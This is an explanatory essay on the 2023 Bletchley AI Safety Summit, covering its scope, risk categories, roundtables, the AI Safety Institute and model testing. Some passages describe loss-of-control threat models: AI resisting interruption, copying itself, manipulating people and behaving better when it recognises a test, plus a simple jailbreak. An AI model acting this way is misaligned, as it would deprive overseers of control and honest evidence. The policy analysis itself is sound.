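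The government also named two codebreakers who later wrote about AI, Jack Good and Donald Michie. Good's work makes the venue more apt than the announcement explained, because it includes one of the earliest statements of the loss-of-control problem. In 1965 he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

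Cleverly's history was only partly right. Alan Turing, Good and Michie did discuss machine intelligence during the war, but the field took its name from an American research workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Britain also lost its wartime lead in computing. The government kept Colossus secret for decades, and American companies came to dominate the industry. At London Tech Week, Sunak had praised an earlier British government for funding Charles Babbage's difference engine, a mechanical calculator, but that government eventually stopped paying and Babbage never finished the machine. Both stories are evidence of British inventiveness, but not of an ability to control what becomes of an invention.

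The site was also meant to stand for international cooperation. Iain Standen, who ran the Bletchley Park Trust, said it would once again be "the crucible for international co-ordinated action". But the wartime cooperation was secret and Britain's closest partner was the United States, so that history suited the Western layer of the summit better than the global one. Martin found the location useful, but warned that governments representing most of the world's people would not happily follow what risked looking like "an Anglo-American discussion". He also thought people misremembered Turing, who spent most of his government career protecting British systems rather than breaking into other people's. Martin thought this made Turing a good model for AI policy, because he had built security in from the start.

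Bletchley Park is a country estate and museum some 50 miles from London, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*. It suited a small meeting. Official attendance was about 150, while Martin put it at just over a hundred. Small numbers made discussion easier, but Gill reported criticism of the "narrow cast list" before the summit had begun. Martin called the event "more a conference than a summit" and thought the word "summit" led Europeans to expect exhausted leaders arguing over a binding text until four in the morning. The Cambridge researchers warned of "a flashy spectacle for a government on the wane", though they hoped the event had laid a foundation for safer development.

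### British leadership after three years

Gill said the gamble would have paid off if, in three years, Britain was setting the global agenda and was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. When the three years ended in October 2026, the result was mixed. The expert report commissioned at Bletchley had reached its second full edition, and Britain's institute had many imitators.

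Britain had not kept control of the agenda, however. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. In Paris, Britain and the United States declined to sign the main statement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the series might no longer play the role envisaged at Bletchley, but that other states could still help bring the major powers together.

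In March, Chatham House (2026) reached the bleaker conclusion that international AI governance had failed because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, not because anyone lacked foresight. If so, Britain's method is seriously limited, because a summit can help governments see a danger and meet each other but can do little about their reasons for competing.

The question became urgent again when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. British analysts now mostly discussed the country as a "middle power", which Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) defined as any internationally influential country other than the United States and China. It recommended "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects. Two other Chatham House papers dealt with AI. *What the UK government should do on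 AI and tech policy* (2026) had advised the next prime minister to build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) said that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help.

This claim is more modest than Sunak's but still hard to act on. Brookings, an American think tank, observed that middle powers tend to support frameworks convened by Washington when they have not built their own. Its example was Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) added that nobody knew whether, or on what terms, Britain would have access to the most important AI systems. It also quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that nations had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped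 by it". Sunak's team had said much the same three years earlier, though Clifford's version included a date that people could check.

Burnham sought a global AI deal through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027 and which includes both the United States and China. He was presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four parts: people must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries.

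By 2026, Britain had more to offer than in 2023. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said the institute had over a hundred technical experts, and compared them to the Bletchley codebreakers. But Gill's objection about policy at home still applied. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, records that the government elected in 2024 promised to address the lack of rules on frontier development but had yet to do so. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December that ministers would again seek international agreement before a dedicated law. Narayan had told an interviewer that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese said Narayan was overstating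 this, because training on unlicensed material may lead to a lawsuit but is not banned.

The US government is a bigger obstacle. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) describes American pressure for light regulation at a G20 meeting in September, where Demis Hassabis called for safety tests. All 20 members then backed an approach that favoured existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The approach resembles Britain's white paper of March 2023. It leaves little room for the global regulator that Sunak's team once hoped to host, but Burnham's four principles could survive because they do not require a new regulator.

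In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article from December, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain could use its presidency to lead on safeguards against loss of control, but only with the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, listed difficulties including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Britain could still bring the industry together. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that on 4 December King Charles hosted technology leaders who unveiled principles for heading off "existential risks".

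The timetable may be the hardest of these problems. Sunak chose the date and guests for his 2023 summit and held it within five months of announcing it. The G20 gives Burnham a forum that already includes both superpowers, but its leaders do not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

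## What the summit counted as a safety risk

The British government used "safety" in both a wide and a narrow sense when it planned the summit. In an introduction to the summit published on 25 September 2023, officials noted that AI safety had no agreed definition and suggested that it was best understood as preventing and reducing harm from AI. The harm could be deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic, and it could affect one person or the whole world. By that definition, a lender's biased algorithm is a safety problem. The summit itself covered much less, because officials limited it to certain AI systems and then to certain kinds of harm.

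### Which AI systems were in scope

The government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many different kinds of work and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". In autumn 2023, this included the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard.

This definition compares models with each other and does not test whether they are dangerous. In July, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations had proposed a different definition. According to the law firm Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, it covered highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that might be dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". Applying it requires someone to judge how dangerous a model could be, which is harder than comparing abilities, as the British definition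 requires, when nobody can predict what a new model will do.

The word "today's" makes the definition of frontier AI ambiguous. If it refers to 2023, every later model as good as GPT-4 counts as frontier AI. If it refers to the time of reading, GPT-4 stopped counting once better models replaced it, even though it was no less dangerous than before. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the talks began.

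The summit's scope differed slightly from the definition. A diagram in the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* shows that the scope covered frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a few. The scope excluded low-risk narrow systems and foundation models below the frontier.

The summit's scope included biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or other biological agents, although they are not frontier AI because they do only one kind of work. Officials gave models for bioengineering as their example of dangerous narrow AI. They could not know whether the riskiest future systems would be general or narrow, and a general model might use a narrow one as a tool. A chatbot that can operate protein-design software makes it usable by people who could not run it themselves. Developers often release biological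 design tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to impose.

The summit's scope excluded freely downloadable language models somewhat less capable than the best, a choice that is hard to defend. Officials themselves explained that an open release is permanent and that users can cheaply remove a model's safety features. If the best model of one year can help an attacker, so can a downloadable model that matches it a year later, and no company can monitor its use or withdraw it. Delegates discussed the problem anyway, and Clifford told MPs that open release would be one of the thorniest issues for policymakers.

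A facial-recognition system is also narrow, but it does not help anyone build a weapon or break into a network, so the government presumably classed it as low-risk. That label covers only the dangers the summit was about. It leaves out other serious harms, such as the police arresting someone because of a false match.

A biased chatbot that ran on GPT-4 was in scope as a system, but in September the government considered bias a matter for other forums. If the chatbot ran on an older or smaller model, neither the system nor the bias was in scope.

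### Misuse and loss of control

The government said in September that the summit would focus on two kinds of harm. One was misuse, in which somebody uses AI to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, develop a dangerous technology or interfere with a critical system. AI reduces the skill an attacker needs. In biology, a model can explain a subject at the user's level, advise on obtaining materials and suggest why an experiment failed. In cyberattacks, it can write messages that trick people into giving away passwords, imitate a trusted person's voice or help rewrite malicious software to avoid detection. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 users could often get round this with simple methods, such as instructing the model to begin its answer by agreeing.

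The size of the danger depends on what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. Officials admitted that studies had not yet properly compared models with web search. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later reported that models and search engines often gave users broadly the same information. Models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, which a search engine could not, but they were wrong so often that they might make a novice less capable.

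Officials described loss of control less clearly in September, as risks from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions. The discussion paper explained it more fully and set out two ways it could happen.

One risk was that people would gradually lose control to AI, without any developer intending it. Organisations would give more decisions to AI because it was cheaper or more effective than people, their competitors would do the same, and users would trust the systems more than they should. Once the economy depended on those systems, it would be hard to take the decisions back. Officials compared this to climate change, which is difficult to stop even when many people can see it happening.

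The other is an AI system that actively reduces human control. It would need a disposition to do this and enough ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person who gives the system a harmful goal, or from training that leaves it with a goal nobody intended. Many goals are easier to pursue if people cannot interrupt the system, so even a harmless-sounding goal could lead it to resist control.

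A system's relevant abilities were manipulating people, breaking into computers, and surviving and copying itself across the internet. In 2023, no system could copy itself and adapt this way, though researchers had found that some could do parts of the task. The evidence on manipulation was a little stronger. In one online experiment, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model whose output favoured one side, and in a later survey they agreed with that side considerably more often.

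The two categories overlap. If a terrorist gives an AI system the goal of preserving itself, misuse has caused the loss of control.

### The objectives and the eight roundtables

The first day's programme, which the government published on 16 October, covered more than these two categories. Delegates divided into roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what to do about them. Each roundtable had 35 members, according to *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (Margetts, 2023), an Oxford political scientist's account of attending.

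The table shows the kinds of harm discussed at each roundtable and which of the government's five objectives best fits the roundtable's topic. The chairs' names come from the UK government's published summaries.

| Roundtable | Chair | Harms | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian industry minister | Misuse | Shared understanding |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Misuse and loss of control | Shared understanding |
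| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister | Loss of control | Shared understanding |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Election disruption, bias, crime, inequality | Shared understanding |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British technology secretary | Misuse and loss of control | Measures for organisations |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Misuse, loss of control and social harms | International collaboration |
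| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Global safety, wellbeing and inequality | International collaboration |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British chief scientific adviser | Existing risks, unsafe design, concentrated power | Joint research |

The fifth objective, showing AI's benefits, had no roundtable of its own. The organisers gave it a panel discussion on education instead.

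Some of the conclusions went beyond British policy. Teo's group found that people could control current models fairly easily, because the models needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. But the group also thought it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some frontier development in the near term, which Britain had never asked companies to do. Donelan's group concluded that companies' own safety policies were only a baseline and that governments still needed to set standards and regulate.

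### How confident the government was

The discussion paper had two annexes, one on future risks and one on security. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) states that officials drew on sources including intelligence assessments. Eight outside experts commented on the main paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who was worried about human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The reviewers did not endorse the paper, and the government said it was not a statement of policy.

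Officials were most confident about misuse. They wrote that frontier AI would "almost certainly" keep making attacks easier for less skilled people, and that it was likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse. They did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end, though they thought defenders might fall behind at first. They also thought future systems might carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and the attacks by AI agents reported in 2026 suggest they were right.

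They were less sure about biological risks. Experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger, current systems still had a limited effect, and anyone attempting new laboratory work faced significant practical barriers.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covered a shorter period. Officials judged that by 2025 the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. According to the extract in Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK* (2023), they expected the most likely and most damaging risks of that period to be digital, such as cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse. Most of these are familiar crimes, unlike the catastrophes for which the summit became known.

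Officials recorded disagreement on almost every point about loss of control. They called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Some researchers thought AI development would lead to it by default, while others doubted that anyone could judge how plausible such scenarios were.

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The paper concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and prevent anyone from switching it off. The experts' estimates of when artificial general intelligence would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said it never would. The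 paper also warned that many people who predicted an early arrival had a commercial interest in doing so, while independent experts generally could not examine the companies' systems.

Teo's roundtable reached the same conclusion about existential risk a week later, in almost the same words. The similarity suggests that the chair's summary drew on the annex, so it should not count as separate evidence.

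"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a low standard that many improbable disasters would meet. It is enough to justify more research, which officials asked for in the discussion paper, but it does not explain why a summit should have put loss of control ahead of harms that were already happening. To justify that priority, the government also had to argue that somebody else was dealing with those harms.

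### The case for a narrow agenda

In September the government accepted that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were real risks, but argued that they were best dealt with through existing international bodies and national policies, whose work the summit should not duplicate. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 all had AI projects under way, and in Britain the March white paper had given the task to existing regulators.

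Emran Mian, the DSIT official, told MPs that Britain already had regulators able to act on specific harms, but could not test frontier models before release. The summit and the new testing institute were meant to fill that gap.

Clifford also argued that the companies building frontier models should bear the cost of safety. Only a few rich companies could afford to train these models, while thousands of small firms built products on them. Testing the underlying model would spare the small firms from checks they could not afford. As he put it, "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". Testing the model works well for dangers that come with it, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon, but less well for unfair hiring, which can also result from how an employer uses a model or from software unrelated to frontier AI.

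Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that the government planned for about 100 participants because it wanted a focused discussion, and that Clifford blamed the small venue for the limit. This helps to explain why so few people were invited, but not why officials prioritised some harms over others.

The agenda had outside supporters. The Centre for Future Generations thought frontier AI's unusual properties made governments' focus on it understandable, and saw no reason for that focus to lead them to neglect older systems. In *After the Summit*, a University of Southampton paper, Hawes and Hall (2023) pointed out that no other forum seemed about to organise international work on long-term risks, and they doubted that the summit had held back work on near-term ones. Wendy Hall knew the alternatives well as a member of the UN's new advisory body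 on AI.

The claim that others were dealing with present harms was weakest in Britain. On 8 November the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) from disrupting an election. Mian did not know, and said the government would answer in its response to the white paper consultation. But the King had already announced the last legislative programme before the election, and it contained no AI bill. Clark also said public bodies had produced only six reports under a voluntary standard for disclosing the algorithms they use.

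Mian replied that the Information Commissioner was already taking enforcement action over AI, and that Parliament had just given the media regulator new powers over online harm. He said officials had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. But the exchange showed that ministers had left present harms to British regulators before establishing whether every regulator could deal with them.

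### The objection from unions and civil society

On 30 October, two days before the opening, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI.

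*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, by Cantwell-Corn (2023), one of the organisers, lists signatories including American, European and international union federations representing tens of millions of workers, human rights groups such as Amnesty International and Liberty, and the technology organisation Mozilla. People associated with the Alan Turing Institute, which had hosted one of the government's preparatory events, also signed.

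They objected to both the subject and the guest list. They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculation about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Meanwhile, they wrote, people were losing their jobs because of an algorithm, or being treated unfairly over a loan because of their identity or postcode. The letter also listed biometric surveillance, discredited methods of predicting crime, and the growing power of a few technology companies at the expense of artists and small businesses.

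The signatories wanted a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed. They argued that solving present problems would also help in managing future ones. The Government Office for Science partly agreed, having written in its annex that reducing today's risks was likely to be good preparation for some future ones.

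Many of the letter's examples involve narrow software, such as credit scoring and predictive policing. Spending more time on bias in frontier models would therefore have addressed only part of the complaint. To satisfy the signatories, the government would have had to change both the technologies and the harms that the summit covered.

Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, made a similar objection on behalf of countries outside the rich world. He wrote that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling the data used to train AI. In Santiago, residents were fighting a planned Google data centre expected to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. The summit programme published two weeks earlier included harms to society, so he was wrong to say that the summit would address only misuse and loss of control. But the topics listed there did not include working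 conditions, job losses or the environment.

### The officials' reply

Mian told MPs that the division between present and future risks had been "massively oversold". He said models were improving so quickly that some risks people called long-term might arrive soon. Companies worked on bias as well as on extreme dangers, and the civil society groups at Bletchley did not all take the same side. Clifford agreed that bias, election interference and misinformation were "dimensions of safety".

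Bias was on the summit programme of 16 October, and the discussion paper, released the week before the open letter, had a section on harms to society alongside those on misuse and loss of control. Officials wrote in the paper that discrimination by a model can be seen as an alignment problem, since the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. They noted that developers usually cannot fix it by deleting race and gender from the training data, because models infer both from details such as names and locations. The open letter cannot have led officials to include these topics, though earlier criticism may have.

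Members of Schaake's roundtable on integration into society concluded that frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They applied the word "existential" to institutions, while others at Bletchley used it about human survival. The roundtable's members wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, to test models in the settings where people use them, and to include ordinary citizens on advisory boards.

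Clifford's best evidence was a demonstration by the Taskforce, which was then becoming the AI Safety Institute. He said that a model gave less ambitious advice when it received cues that the user was working class. The institute published details in February 2024. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, and varied their sex and their parents' occupations. The model played the part of a friend who had come to know the teenager and recommended a career. For one teenager interested in French and history, the results were:

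| Recommended career | More affluent parents | Less affluent parents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | 93% | 13% |
| Historian | 4% | 74% |

The gap is large, and the teenager's interests were the same in both cases. But the comparison covers only one profile and one model, and the institute said its summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to serve as robust evaluations. People may also disagree about whether a historian is less ambitious than a diplomat, although the researchers were concerned with how such advice affects future earnings.

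The demonstration and the roundtable disprove the claim that the summit ignored present harms, but they do not show that it gave those harms equal weight. Only one of the four sessions on risk was mainly about them, and Clifford said the agreement on testing concerned "the most extreme risks". Officials also returned to the narrow meaning of safety when it suited them. Later in the same hearing, Mian contrasted safety with "non-safety issues" that arise when people use AI, and said sector regulators would handle those.

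Hawes and Hall defended the summit's choice of subject but found it "more difficult to disagree with" the criticism that few human rights groups had attended. Margetts, one of the few academics there, had arrived with low expectations because of the focus on existential risk. She left thinking that the day had been important and that governments should study such risks whatever they believed about them, but she was irritated by speakers who kept repeating that science fiction had become science fact.

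Clifford expected "fierce international debate" about whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. The Declaration mentioned both catastrophic and everyday harms, and the science report commissioned at Bletchley later took a broad approach. Its 2026 edition divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Systemic risks include the effects of AI on jobs, which the British government had left to other forums in September 2023.

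## Building a government team able to test AI models

The Government Office for Science had warned that independent experts generally could not examine the AI companies' systems. Ministers were in the same position in spring 2023, because they employed almost nobody who could check a company's claim that a new model was safe or alarming. Hogarth and Clifford said the government lacked "state capacity", meaning the staff, computers and access to models that a government needs to reach its own judgement. Hogarth wrote in September, in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), that without neutral testers there was a risk of "AI companies marking their own homework". Sunak used the same metaphor when he closed the summit.

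Mian gave MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee three reasons for building a public team. Companies were rushing to market, nobody should rely on them to assess themselves, and the science of testing was so new that it needed public money. Clifford used the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had spent six months testing, mostly with its own staff. He thought this was responsible, but said private companies did not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them. He also thought OpenAI had been able to wait only because it had no significant rival with a similar chat product.

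A government team with intelligence contacts could supply the missing knowledge. But it could do little about competitive pressure, because government tests also take time, and a company in a hurry would have the same reason to cut them short. Only a power to delay releases would remove that pressure, and ministers did not propose one.

### From an industrial project to a safety team

Ministers announced the Taskforce in March 2023 as part of a review of foreign and defence policy, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described its original purpose as building "sovereign" British capability in foundation models and spreading their use across the economy. The Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to be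 a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they presented safety mainly as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt AI.

The government modelled the Taskforce on the team that had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The Taskforce's chair would come from outside the civil service, report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and have delegated authority to make decisions quickly. This arrangement could give the Taskforce the vaccine team's speed but not its bargaining power, because the vaccine team had large orders to place, while the Taskforce would soon be asking companies for access to their most valuable products without buying anything.

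The Taskforce's purpose changed in June. Sunak boasted at London Tech Week that his government was spending more on AI safety than any other, but he was counting the same £100 million that ministers had intended for infrastructure and procurement seven weeks earlier. His claim was true only if the Taskforce dropped much of its original plan, which it largely did. Ministers named Hogarth as chair on 18 June and made safety research before the summit a key focus, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth described its mission as evaluating risk at the frontier.

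Mian told MPs in November that the £100 million covered that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep up this level of funding until the end of the decade.

### Recruits, advisers and partners

When Hogarth arrived at DSIT, the department of about 1,500 civil servants had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second report.

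The figures show that the team grew fast, but not how many people it employed or how much of their time they spent on it. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge joined to help plan the research before the summit. A later report from the AI Security Institute gives a firmer figure of more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

The October recruits came from different sides of the argument over what counted as safety. Jade Leung had led work at OpenAI on the governance of artificial general intelligence. Rumman Chowdhury specialised in harms to society and had run a large public event where people tried to make chatbots misbehave. Ollie Ilott, the director, was a civil servant who had run Sunak's domestic private office.

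The advisory board combined AI researchers with security officials. Yoshua Bengio sat on it with Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI. The security members were Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, represented people who would encounter AI in everyday services. Clifford was the board's vice-chair as well as summit envoy.

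By the end of October the Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, which let it borrow skills it had no time to develop. ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt. Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour and advised on loss of control. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and the Collective Intelligence Project sent its two founders to design tests for social harms. OpenMined built software to give researchers controlled access to models. The other partners were Redwood Research, RAND, Gryphon Scientific, Advai, Faculty and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement in May.

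### The negotiations over access

These people still needed models to test. On 12 June Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". TIME reported that he had secured the promise at the Downing Street meeting in May, and that officials had negotiated its wording with the companies but not the technical details. Early access suggests testing before release, but because the promise said "early or priority", a company could arguably keep it by putting the government first in the queue on release day. A week after the announcement, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

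According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street also didn't know whether the companies would hand over model weights, whether testers could run the models on secure government computers, or whether they would get only a link to a model on the company's own machines.

The government asked for the weights of the companies' models, which would have let its researchers run a model on their own computers, study its internal workings and ask it about classified subjects in private. The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and if one government received them, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. The companies had also spent millions of dollars protecting their models from hackers.

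Officials then concluded that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, by typing questions and studying the answers. They dropped the request, and TIME reports that they privately admitted it had been a mistake. They also decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, because an offended company could withdraw its models altogether.

Clifford gave MPs a different emphasis on 8 November. He said the government was not asking for full weights "at this stage" because it needed models in the form the public would use. He did not mention an earlier refusal, so MPs who heard only him would have thought Britain had chosen the limit. The two accounts could both be true, since officials may have been refused full weights and then found a good reason to accept the limit.

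His reasoning was sound for ordinary misuse. He told MPs that the government should test a chatbot as a chatbot, an openly released model with its weights, and a model that customers can fine-tune by fine-tuning it. This covers what customers could do with the product, but not what a thief could do with stolen weights, unless the company also lends testers a version without safeguards. It is even weaker for testing loss of control, because conversations give limited evidence of why a model behaves as it does, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, later told TIME that, with the access the institute then had, some experiments could be done only inside the companies. He said the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

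The government and the companies still had to agree on who could watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company able to see the government's questions could adjust its model to pass the tests while leaving the dangerous behaviour in place. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. Clifford called this "logging-free access" and said it also meant no future model would learn from the government's questions.

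In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models, and used substitutes instead. Irving explained that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed expert advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one. This method is reasonable, but it gives up part of the advantage that Clifford claimed for governments. Officials could use secret knowledge to choose the questions and judge the answers, but they could not include it in the questions.

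Official descriptions of the access changed during the talks. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". On 30 October he wrote that the Taskforce had been working with them since June "to secure" it. On 8 November, five months after Sunak's announcement, Clifford said that some access had begun but that officials were still negotiating the formal agreements, which he called hugely complex.

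### Summit demonstrations and a permanent institute

The summit gave the Taskforce its first deadline. Its researchers and partners prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, the subjects of the four roundtables on risk. Clifford and Mian told MPs that the Taskforce's findings had opened the sessions. Mian admitted that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. It still helped the diplomacy, because ministers from 28 countries could begin by discussing something they had just watched a model do. Britain could also show them evidence from its own staff rather than rely on a company's presentation.

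Sunak had announced a week before the summit that the Taskforce would become permanent, and it became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. Hogarth stayed on as chair and kept the same advisory board. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the Institute's mission as reducing the risk that sudden advances in AI would take Britain, and humanity, by surprise. Its first job was to set up a process for testing the models expected in 2024, including openly released ones, before they came out. It would have priority use of new public supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, and it began with two partners, its new American counterpart and Singapore.

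Ministers gave the institute no regulatory powers. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quoted the founding document as saying that the institute's tests would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" and that it would have no responsibility for release decisions. Officials had a scientific reason for not certifying models as safe. A test can find a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is absent, since a better question might bring it out. Nobody in government could stop the release of a model in which the testers had found something dangerous, because ministers had decided against an AI law in March.

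In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, seven company leaders praised the institute and looked forward to working with it, but none of them promised in these statements to hand over a model. Germany was less enthusiastic than the other governments quoted, saying that it was "interestedly taking notice".

### What the testing statement promised

The same afternoon, Sunak chaired a session on testing AI models with like-minded countries and companies, but without China. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also took part.

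Clifford said the organisers had invited nine developers. They started with the seven that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in the summer: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They added Mistral, a young French company that favoured open release, and Elon Musk's xAI. The official list has ten names because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately.

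The UK government's text has three main parts:

- **Shared principles.** The participants acknowledged that developers and governments should assess new frontier models before and after release, including for dangers to national security and serious harm to society.
- **Developers' role.** Developers have a responsibility to design and carry out safety tests, and to deal with the risks they find.
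- **Governments' role.** Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test the models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in testing, work towards shared standards and pass results to other countries where people would use the model.

The text uses weak verbs. Participants "recognised", "acknowledged" and "expressed the shared ambition", and governments "will plan to" cooperate. It does not require companies to give anyone a model, set a deadline for doing so or set out what happens if tests go badly. Governments were to act under their own laws, and Britain had no law requiring companies to give access.

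The text also gave the main role to the country where a company develops its model, which for most of the nine companies was the United States. Britain could expect to see results because people there used the models, and it could test them as a partner, but it had much of a claim to be the home government only for Google DeepMind.

British officials made the agreement sound firmer. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would jointly test models before and after release. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to provide access for testing extreme risks before release, but the statement he referred them to contains no such promise. He may have been describing what the companies had said at the meeting, or the separate talks with the three leading laboratories.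 UKTN reported in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

It was voluntary, as Clifford told MPs. Alongside its own announcement, the British government published a comment from Richard Marles, the Australian deputy prime minister, who said voluntary commitments were good but "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

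### The testing record since Bletchley

By January 2025, according to TIME, the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. The table adds two later cases.

| Model | Developer | What access the institute had |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | Before release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Before release |
| o1 | OpenAI | Before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Only after release in March 2025 |
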